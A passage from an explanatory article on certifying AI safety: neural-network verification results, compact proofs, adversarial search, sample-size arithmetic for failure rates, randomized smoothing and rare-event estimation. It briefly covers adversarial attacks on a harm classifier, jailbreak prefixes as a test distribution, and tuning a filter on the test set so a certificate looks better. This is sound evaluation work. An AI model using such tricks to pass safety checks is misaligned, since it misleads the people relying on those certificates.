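In the competition, a problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can answer that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Only 1,982 of those answers were proofs, and the other 1,182 were counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks, and the winner settled all of those problems. It settled 91% of the rest.

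The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how much depends on the type of network:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice meets stated requirements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | One label for a whole box of sentence vectors | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
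| VGG16 | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size is not the only obstacle. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. But it left 77 of 200 problems unsettled on *transformers* with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain several kinds of nonlinear operation that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already simplified these models to two or three layers, but they had also removed the problems that a basic verifier could easily prove, so 123 out of 200 is a score on the harder cases.

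Progress seems to come from both better algorithms and more participants. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later, there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. They also describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the problem the verifier has already dealt with, which cut running time by more than half on some control problems. *Clip-and-Verify*, the paper by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues that presents this addition, still calls formal verification slow.

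### Whether to believe the verifier

A "proved" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample, because its correctness depends on the verifier's own code.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner. The designers had filtered out nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. ACT's achievement may still be real, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers, and 94 of the fourth-placed tool's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

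One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for this directly by including problems with hidden counterexamples. The winner found 45 of them and received one penalty.

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round numbers when they run it, so the proof and the running network can disagree near the boundary of a property. The organisers fixed one software version and one tolerance to make their verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that no such choice makes a verdict valid for every implementation. A careful claim includes a margin, for example by proving y ≤ 2.9 when the requirement is y ≤ 3.

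Trust is a more pressing question for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its team produced over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems with no recorded error, but few people would rely on code written this way to certify an aircraft. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

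### What "every input" usually means

For image classifiers, S is usually a small ball around one known picture. In the vision-transformer benchmark, a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which may change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. If brightness comes in whole steps of 1/255, that allows about 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, which is far too many to test. The proof applies only to these pictures, which make up about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible pictures of that size.

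Larger balls are harder to certify. In results reported with one benchmark, a classifier had 83.5% ordinary accuracy and, for changes of up to 2/255, 66.0% *certified accuracy*, which is the share of test pictures it labels correctly throughout the ball. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 had 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a mixed claim of the kind introduced earlier: most inputs are safe, with all their neighbours. The part about neighbours has a proof, but "most inputs" rests on a sample of test pictures. (Another technique, randomized smoothing, also certifies balls around inputs, but it gets its guarantee by sampling.)

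When a network has few inputs, the set S can be much more useful. One benchmark in the competition tests controllers for systems with two to six state variables, and its properties must hold over the whole bounded range of states. The winner proved the property in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. ACAS Xu is also in this group because its properties cover regions of possible encounters between aircraft.

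A "small change" to text has no standard meaning, so safeNLP converts each sentence and several paraphrases into vectors of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must show that a classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A paraphrase nobody thought of can fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

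### Proofs about transformers

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the competition's method, bounding the output near a known input, to a small language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019). It aims to prove that the model's highest-scoring next token stays the same within a small neighbourhood of that input. Tracking all 50,257 possible tokens precisely is infeasible, so the method tracks a limited number closely and uses a cruder bound for the rest.

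This is far more than 76,000 parameters, but the result still falls well short of a safety claim. The neighbourhood consists of small changes to numbers inside the model, so the result doesn't cover rewordings of the prompt. At one setting, an attack also changed the model's answer on two samples that the method had certified, which the paper calls a soundness violation.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing the algorithm a network has learned makes a proof about its performance shorter. *Mechanistic interpretability* means working out that algorithm from the network's weights. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models all work in much the same way. They attend more to larger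 numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then output whatever they attended to.

The theorems give a lower bound b on the model's average accuracy over D, the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. This is a distributional claim with ε = 1 − b, and it has no δ because it is proved rather than estimated from a sample.

A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, at the cost of about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. They checked only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and assumed the worst about how the rest combine. Other strategies relied more heavily on their account of the algorithm:

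| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the weights further, with cruder error bounds | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The next proof takes about four million times less work than the brute-force proof, but its bound on the error rate is 4.7% instead of 0.08%. The weakest bound in the table is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless, because it guarantees no better accuracy than random guessing, which would be right 1.6% of the time.

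Shorter proofs are less accurate because they have to use the worst possible value for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that the errors from these unexplained parts accumulate, which they consider a key challenge for the approach. For example, if each of 12 layers can at worst double an error, the worst-case bound for an initial error of 0.001 is about 4. The proof has to use that bound, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice, unless it includes an explanation of why they cancel.

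A better explanation can make a proof shorter and its bound tighter, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to measure how good an explanation is. This may turn out to be their main use, because a bound of 4.7% on a toy model doesn't help someone who needs 10⁻⁶ for a large one. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for transformers that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related group operations, but they still had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving such proofs from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler features.

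### Searching for a counterexample

If no proof is available, the easier substitute is to search S for an input that fails. A common method, *projected gradient descent*, starts from a point in S and calculates which small change would move the output most towards failure. It makes that change, moves the new point back into S if it is outside, and repeats these steps. The search is usually run from many starting points.

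On the worked network, a search for large outputs that starts at (0.2, 0.1), where both units are active, increases x₁ to 1, where y reaches its true maximum of 2. At (−0.5, 0.1) both units are inactive, so small changes to the input don't affect y and a search that starts there never moves. The same happens from any starting point in one quarter of the square, whether or not the claim is true.

The 2026 competition provides a larger test. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs this kind of search before trying simple bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner found 1,182. A basic search is therefore worth running, because it catches most of the known failures. On SoundnessBench, however, SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45, so anyone relying on SuperSimple's search alone would have had no sign that those networks could fail.

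If a search would probably have found a failing input had one existed, finding none is evidence that none exists. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a failing input exists. If a search that would find such an input 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 9%. If the search would find one only 1% of the time, the chance stays at almost 50%. For rare failures, nobody knows how likely the search was to find one. Developers can estimate this by planting failures and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones.

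Adversarial training also uses searches like these. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it to aim for reliability high enough to avoid even one catastrophic failure in deployment, with a harmless task as a stand-in. One language model continued stories, and a second acted as a classifier that had to filter out any continuation in which someone got injured. The team trained the classifier on an initial set of stories, attacked it, and added the results of the attacks to its training data. The extra training did not worsen its performance on ordinary stories.

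The paper states that success requires the attacks to cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough. Nobody knows how to check that for text. One can measure how long a person needs to find a failure, and a longer time helps against attackers who give up easily. But a worst-case claim is false if any input in the set fails, however long that input takes to find.

### How a valid proof can still mislead

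A proof can be free of mistakes and still support very little if the set of inputs it covers is empty. This problem is harder to notice than a vacuous bound on accuracy, where the number is obviously poor. In the competition's format, a property describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves the claim by showing that no such input exists. If someone mistypes the limits on x₁ and requires it to be both above 1 and below −1, no input qualifies, and the verifier correctly reports a proof. With the same mistake, it would also report a proof of the opposite claim. Checking that some ordinary inputs are in S helps catch such errors.

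S can also be non-empty but still too small to matter. One benchmark concerns indoor robots that recognise objects while their camera moves, by, for example, 0.01 millimetres, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. The winner proved 93 of its 100 properties. The benchmark is useful to people who build verifiers, but a robot that moves across a room immediately leaves the set the proofs cover.

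Finally, the failure predicate C may not cover some harmful behavior. In a benchmark based on YOLO, a system that detects objects in pictures, the property holds if at least one of the system's boxes still identifies the original object after small changes to the picture. A network that kept detecting a real car but also reported a pedestrian who wasn't there would satisfy this property, and a vehicle using that network might brake hard for no reason. The GPT-2 result has a similar limitation, since its predicate concerns whether the next token changes, and a proof that the model's answer stays the same doesn't show that the original answer was harmless.

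## Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Proofs get harder as networks grow, but the number of samples needed to bound a failure rate stays the same, and the tester doesn't have to look inside the model. However, sampling supports only a distributional claim, and the procedure has a probability of up to δ of giving a false bound.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. This includes the weights, the operator's instructions, the temperature, any tools and any filter on the output, since changing any of them can change the failure rate.
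2. Write down D, C, ε and δ, the number of samples n, and how many failures still count as a pass.
3. Draw n inputs independently from D and run the model once on each.
4. Apply the judge to every output and count the failures, k.
5. Compute an upper bound on the failure probability from n, k and δ. If it is at most ε, the tester can make the claim.

Runs that crash or time out should count as failures. If 3,000 of 3 million runs end in an error message, dropping them could hide a failure rate of up to 10⁻³. A benchmark of handwritten prompts also isn't a sample from D, unless D is defined as a random draw from that benchmark.

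### How many samples are enough

Let p be the true failure probability under D. If p is greater than ε, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ < (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

The tester wants this chance to be at most δ, and e^(−εn) ≤ δ holds when

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

This is the *zero-failure rule*. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(20) is about 3.0, so the tester needs about 3.0 million failure-free samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this only to 6.9 million, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence increases it to 3.0 billion.

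If some runs fail, the standard tool is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*. It is the failure probability u at which a system would produce k or fewer failures in n runs exactly a fraction δ of the time:

Σ (n choose i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure rule, (1 − u)ⁿ = δ. The table shows what a claim of ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence requires, and how often a system with half that failure rate would pass.

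| Failures allowed | Samples needed | Chance of passing if p = 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest samples, but it rejects most systems whose failure rate is only moderately below the claimed limit. Even a system with p = 10⁻⁷, ten times below the limit, has a 26% chance of failing it. A developer who expects a failure rate near the limit should plan for a larger sample and allow some failures.

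### What the confidence statement means

"95% confidence" describes the procedure. If many testers followed it on many systems, at most 5% of the systems that violate the claim would pass. It doesn't mean that a system has a 95% probability of meeting the claim once it passes, because that probability also depends on what share of the systems tested meet the claim.

Suppose 1,000 systems take the 3.0-million-sample test. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 have p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just over the limit. All ten good systems pass, and so do about 37 of the others, since each has a 3.7% chance of passing. Nearly four in five of the systems that pass therefore exceed the claimed limit, though only by 10%. A much worse system, with p = 10⁻⁵, would have about a one in ten trillion chance of passing.

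A *Bayesian* analysis does give the probability that the claim is true. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs about p before the test, and updates it on the results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that engineers use the word "confidence" for both this probability and the classical confidence level, and base decisions on either in the same way, although the two have radically different meanings.

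### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge computes C perfectly. Suppose instead that it catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good outputs. The rate of flags is then

s × p + f × (1 − p).

If f = 10⁻⁴, a model that never fails still gets about 300 flags in 3 million runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the flag rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. More samples only bring it closer to 10⁻⁴, so no number of samples can certify 10⁻⁶ from these flags alone. The usual remedy is for a person to read the flagged outputs. Reading 300 is easy, and if the reader finds no real failures, k is zero.

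Missed failures are harder to deal with, since nobody reads the outputs that the judge didn't flag. If the judge catches 80% of failures and never flags a good output, zero flags in n runs bounds 0.8 × p, where p is the failure rate. The bound on p is therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large as it would be with a perfect judge, and certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 3.7 million samples with no flags instead of 3.0 million.

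The 80% is itself an estimate. If a tester plants 100 known failures and the judge catches 80, the 95% lower bound on its catch rate is about 72%, which raises the requirement to about 4.1 million. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has only 90% confidence.

The estimated catch rate again applies only to failures like the planted ones. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, such as an unfamiliar chemical route or a bug in code written in a language it handles poorly, the catch rate for that kind is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

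### Mistakes in the sampling

Extending a test after a failure raises the chance of wrongly passing a system above δ, unless the plan allows for it. Suppose a tester plans for 3.0 million samples, sees one failure, and continues to 4.7 million, the requirement with one failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of no failures in the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of one failure there and none in the extension, so the error is 7.6%. If the tester keeps extending until the bound is low enough, such a system will eventually pass with probability 1. The tester can look more than once if the plan divides δ between the looks. With 2.5% for each, the tester needs 3.7 million samples with no failures, or 5.6 million with one.

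Retesting after each fix causes the same problem. If a developer tests 20 successive versions that are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing δ by 20 keeps that chance below δ and raises the required sample only from 3.0 to 6.0 million.

Tuning on the test set is worse than those retests, which at least use fresh inputs. Suppose p = 10⁻⁵ and the first 3 million prompts reveal 30 failures. The developer adds a filter that blocks only those 30 prompts and runs the same set again. With no failures this time, the formula gives a bound of 10⁻⁶, but if prompts rarely repeat, the failure rate on new ones is still about 10⁻⁵. The formula requires inputs that had no influence on the model. Training on the old failures is fine as long as the next certificate uses new draws.

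Correlated samples also make the bound too low. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test can depend on the one before. If λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure, the probability of n clean tests is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With λ = p the tests are independent and this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. With λ = 1 it is 1 − p, so n clean tests give no more evidence than one. If p = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of about ten, and the chance of 3 million clean tests is 5%. That is the same chance as for independent tests of a system with p = 10⁻⁶, so the clustering reduces the effective sample size to a tenth of the actual number of tests.

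Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when a system effectively resets between inputs, as a chatbot without memory does between conversations. For language models, dependence between tests more often comes from how the tester collected the prompts. Ten outputs for each of 300,000 prompts make 3 million runs, but if failure depends only on the prompt, they count as 300,000 samples and support a bound of 10⁻⁵. The same applies to ten paraphrases of each question. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence outright can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They instead assign a probability to the tests being correlated and compute the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

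### The limit that safety engineers ran into

Engineers certifying aircraft and nuclear plants encountered this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to language models. Two papers in 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability then required of critical software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, or one failure about every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing a single copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A flight controller handles around ten inputs a second, so the allowed failure probability per input is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

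Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. For one program in an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate after each fix. On that trend, reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other paper explains the problem in Bayesian terms. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of a further t clean hours at

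t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is one half, so after a clean record there is only an even chance of going as long again without a failure. The same formula holds approximately when t and t₀ count queries instead of time. A system that has handled 3 million queries without a failure, and gets a million a day, has a 75% chance of no failures in the next day but only a 0.8% chance of none in the next year.

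An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion by starting from a stronger belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that has run for a thousand hours in testing without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor has to believe before the test that the system has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that to 50%.

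A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, its estimated chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that designers should avoid relying on software to have an extremely low failure rate. They cited British nuclear guidelines that barred assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

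Kalra and Paddock made the best-known version of the argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting that rate into the zero-failure rule gives 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. The years in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

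| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', from a test with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it really is 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

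The injury figures show that the obstacle is the rarity of deaths rather than driving itself, since injuries are about 70 times as common. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other kinds of evidence.

Unlike car makers, AI developers can run millions of queries in parallel without endangering anyone. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 1.3 years to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours. They added that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

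For a language model, money is the main limit on how low a failure rate sampling can certify. If a query costs one cent to run and judge, certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ costs $30,000, 10⁻⁹ costs $30 million and 10⁻¹² costs $30 billion. Certifying 10⁻¹², about one failure a year at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, would take 3 trillion test queries, or more than three years of that traffic. In general, showing that at most one failure is expected in the next N queries takes 3N test queries without a failure, so the test has to be larger than the deployment it covers.

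### What has changed since

Computing has become far cheaper, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that simulated tests could by then be very extensive. But other doubts had become more important, they wrote, such as whether the test software and the judge can be trusted. They also wrote that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never claimed that 10⁻⁴ or any other figure is a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Their basic message still held, and the requirements had become stricter. The proposed UK version of one reactor design needed a protection system that fails at most once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for an earlier plant.

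Zhao and colleagues replied to RAND's calculation with *conservative Bayesian inference*, which lets an assessor use prior knowledge without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor states only how confident they were, before road testing, that the car met a strict design goal. The method then uses the least favorable prior consistent with that confidence. If the goal was a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers' and the assessor was 90% sure the car met it, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor was only 10% sure, the same claim requires 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

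These figures can be derived from odds. A prior of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.75, which replaces the 3.0 in the zero-failure rule. For a prior of 10%, the factor is 171 and its logarithm is 5.1. A language model with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a design goal of 10⁻⁸ therefore needs about 750,000 clean samples if the prior is 90%, and about 5.2 million if it is 10%.

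Good prior evidence thus cuts the required testing by a factor of four in this example, which is useful but not enough to make an infeasible test feasible. With only 10,000 failure-free samples, the assessor would have to be 94.95% sure in advance to end up 95% sure. The method also can't support any bound stricter than the design goal, however long the test. Once failures occur, it can require much more testing than RAND's classical method. In an example with 43 deaths on record, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

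Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. A chatbot whose only safeguard is another neural network provides much less basis for a prior.

They also calculate how many miles a changed system needs. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles and the developer is 99% sure that version B is no worse. Version B then needs about 19 million clean miles. If the developer is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than version A did. B needs more because the assessor strongly believed that A met the strict goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. Since AI developers update their models often, a certificate may cover a product for only a short time.

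According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe despite this limitation. He thinks that writing out the probabilistic argument for a claim may show that a similar claim can be proved, usually a more modest one that needs some additional evidence.

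### From samples to every point in a ball

Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a small set, if the developer first builds random noise into the system. This technique is called *randomized smoothing*, and its standard reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Take an ordinary image classifier f and a picture x. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture and record the label that f gives to the result. The *smoothed classifier* g returns whichever label f would give most often over many repetitions. If that label is A and f gives it with probability p > 1/2, then g also returns A for every picture within distance

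R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal random variable falls with probability p, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

The reason is that shifting the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy pictures around it only slightly. The two clouds overlap, so f can't give A almost always in one and rarely in the other. In the worst case, f changes its label at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a shift of length r towards that boundary, the probability of A is

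Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above 1/2 until r reaches R. The argument uses no facts about the inside of f, so it works for a network of any size.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose f gives the same label to 100,000 noisy copies, and the tester accepts a probability of α = 0.001 that the certificate is false (α has the role of δ). The lower bound on p is then 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so R ≈ 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.95. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, a ball of that radius includes every picture in which each number changes by up to 4/255. The vision-transformer benchmark in the verification competition allowed changes of up to 1/255.

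More samples increase the radius only slowly. The radius is 3.2σ with 10,000 agreeing samples, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. Agreement matters more: if 99% of the 100,000 copies get the same label, rather than all of them, the radius falls to about 2.3σ. Raising σ makes the ball larger, but it also adds more noise to the picture, so f makes more mistakes.

Smoothing can support a claim about astronomically many pictures with 100,000 runs because the runs only have to show that one label has a clear majority, not detect a rare event. A geometric argument then extends this result to the nearby pictures. The guarantee applies to g and not to f, so the developer has to deploy g, which needs many runs of f for each answer. Each certificate is also centered on one picture and has its own α, so among 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001, the expected number of false ones is at most ten.

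A version for text cannot add Gaussian noise to words, so it has to randomise something else, such as which words the model sees. The ball then consists of texts that differ from the input by a few edits.

### Certificates for language models

The simplest certificate for a language model applies the Clopper-Pearson method to judged outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compute two-sided 99% confidence intervals for the probability that a model's output is harmful, at two temperature settings. A lower bound above some limit would show that the model is unsafe.

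In one of the paper's cases, no sampled output was harmful, so the lower bound on the failure rate was zero, which holds for any model. The paper also lists as a shortcoming that the bounds can change abruptly as samples accumulate. With 1,000 clean samples, for example, the 99% interval runs from 0 to 0.53%. If the next sample is harmful, the interval becomes 0.0005% to 0.74%. The jump seems reasonable, because the first failure shows that the model can fail. The new interval's width is a bigger problem, since its two ends differ by a factor of nearly 1,500.

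The usefulness of such a certificate depends mostly on D. A tester could define D as a list of dangerous questions, each with a randomly chosen jailbreak prefix (text meant to get around the model's refusals). A bound under that D covers only attackers who use those prefixes. Emde and colleagues' certificate for the health-advice chatbot holds for every prompt, but it bounds the probability of only one forbidden answer at a time.

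The sample size also limits how low a failure rate sampling can certify. At 95% confidence, 100 samples with no failures certify a rate of at most 3%, 1,000 certify at most 0.3% and 10,000 certify at most 0.03%. For a service with a million queries a day, even a 0.03% rate allows up to 300 failures a day.

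## Estimating failures triggered by rare inputs

Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by naive sampling takes 3 billion runs without a failure, nearly all of them on inputs that were unlikely to cause one. Wu and Hilton defined the task of *low probability estimation*, which is to estimate such a probability from far fewer runs. Their methods give an estimate, without the upper bound and δ of a certificate. They ran their models at temperature 0, so whether a failure occurs depends only on the input. Estimating the probability of rare outputs for one fixed prompt needs different methods.

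### Importance sampling

If failures are rare under D, a tester can draw inputs from another distribution Q under which they are common, and then correct for the change. Q is the *proposal distribution*. The correction gives each input a weight, D(x)/Q(x), which is how likely the input is under D compared with Q:

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], where x ~ D, equals the average of C(M(x)) × D(x)/Q(x), where x ~ Q.

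The two sides are equal because sampling from Q produces x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the weight and leaves D(x). Q must give nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce.

Suppose a model reads an eight-digit code, D is uniform over the 10⁸ codes, and the model fails only on 77777777. The failure probability is 10⁻⁸. A tester who suspects that sevens are dangerous could use a proposal that picks each digit independently, choosing 7 with probability 0.75 and splitting the remaining 0.25 equally among the other nine digits. The failing code comes up with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.1 = 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸. Its relative error is about 10%, and naive sampling would need about 10¹⁰ runs for the same accuracy.

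Every failure has the same weight in this example. When the weights differ, a few failures with large weights can dominate the estimate. If the weights' standard deviation among failures is three times their mean, the tester needs about 10,000 runs instead of 1,000.

Missing some of the failures is a worse problem. Suppose the model also fails on 33333333, and the tester doesn't know. The true probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁸, but under this proposal 33333333 comes up about once in 2.8 trillion runs. The tester still gets an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%, and nothing in the results shows that a failure is missing. The method is still right on average, but only because very rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. If 33333333 did come up in 1,000 runs, its weight of about 28,000 would push the estimate to 28, though a probability can't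 exceed 1. Drawing half the inputs from D itself would prevent this by capping every weight at 2, but the tester would still draw 33333333 only about once in 200 million runs.

An importance-sampling estimate is therefore better evidence that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. The estimate is never negative and equals the true probability on average, so by Markov's inequality it is more than 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ thus gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. There is no matching limit on how often the estimate is far too low.

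### Four methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They counted it as a failure when the model's highest-scoring next token was a particular target token, which is harmless in itself. This gave them thousands of rare events whose true probabilities they could measure.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method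 was allowed roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per estimate, which is usually too few for naive sampling to produce the target even once. They developed and finalised the methods using four of the distributions before running them on the other four. The results were similar on both halves.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds a proposal that favours tokens which raise the target's score:

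1. Start with D as the proposal.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal. Use the model's gradient (the rate at which the target's score changes as the input changes) to approximate how much each possible token would raise that score at each position.
3. Average these effects with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more weight.
4. Multiply each token's probability under D by exp(s/T), where s is its average effect and T is an adjustable temperature. Rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1. This is the new proposal.
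5. Repeat for 256 batches and average the importance-sampling estimates from all of them.

With T = 1, a token that raises the score by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to one that has no effect. ITGIS considers each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the target scores highly only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token looks important.

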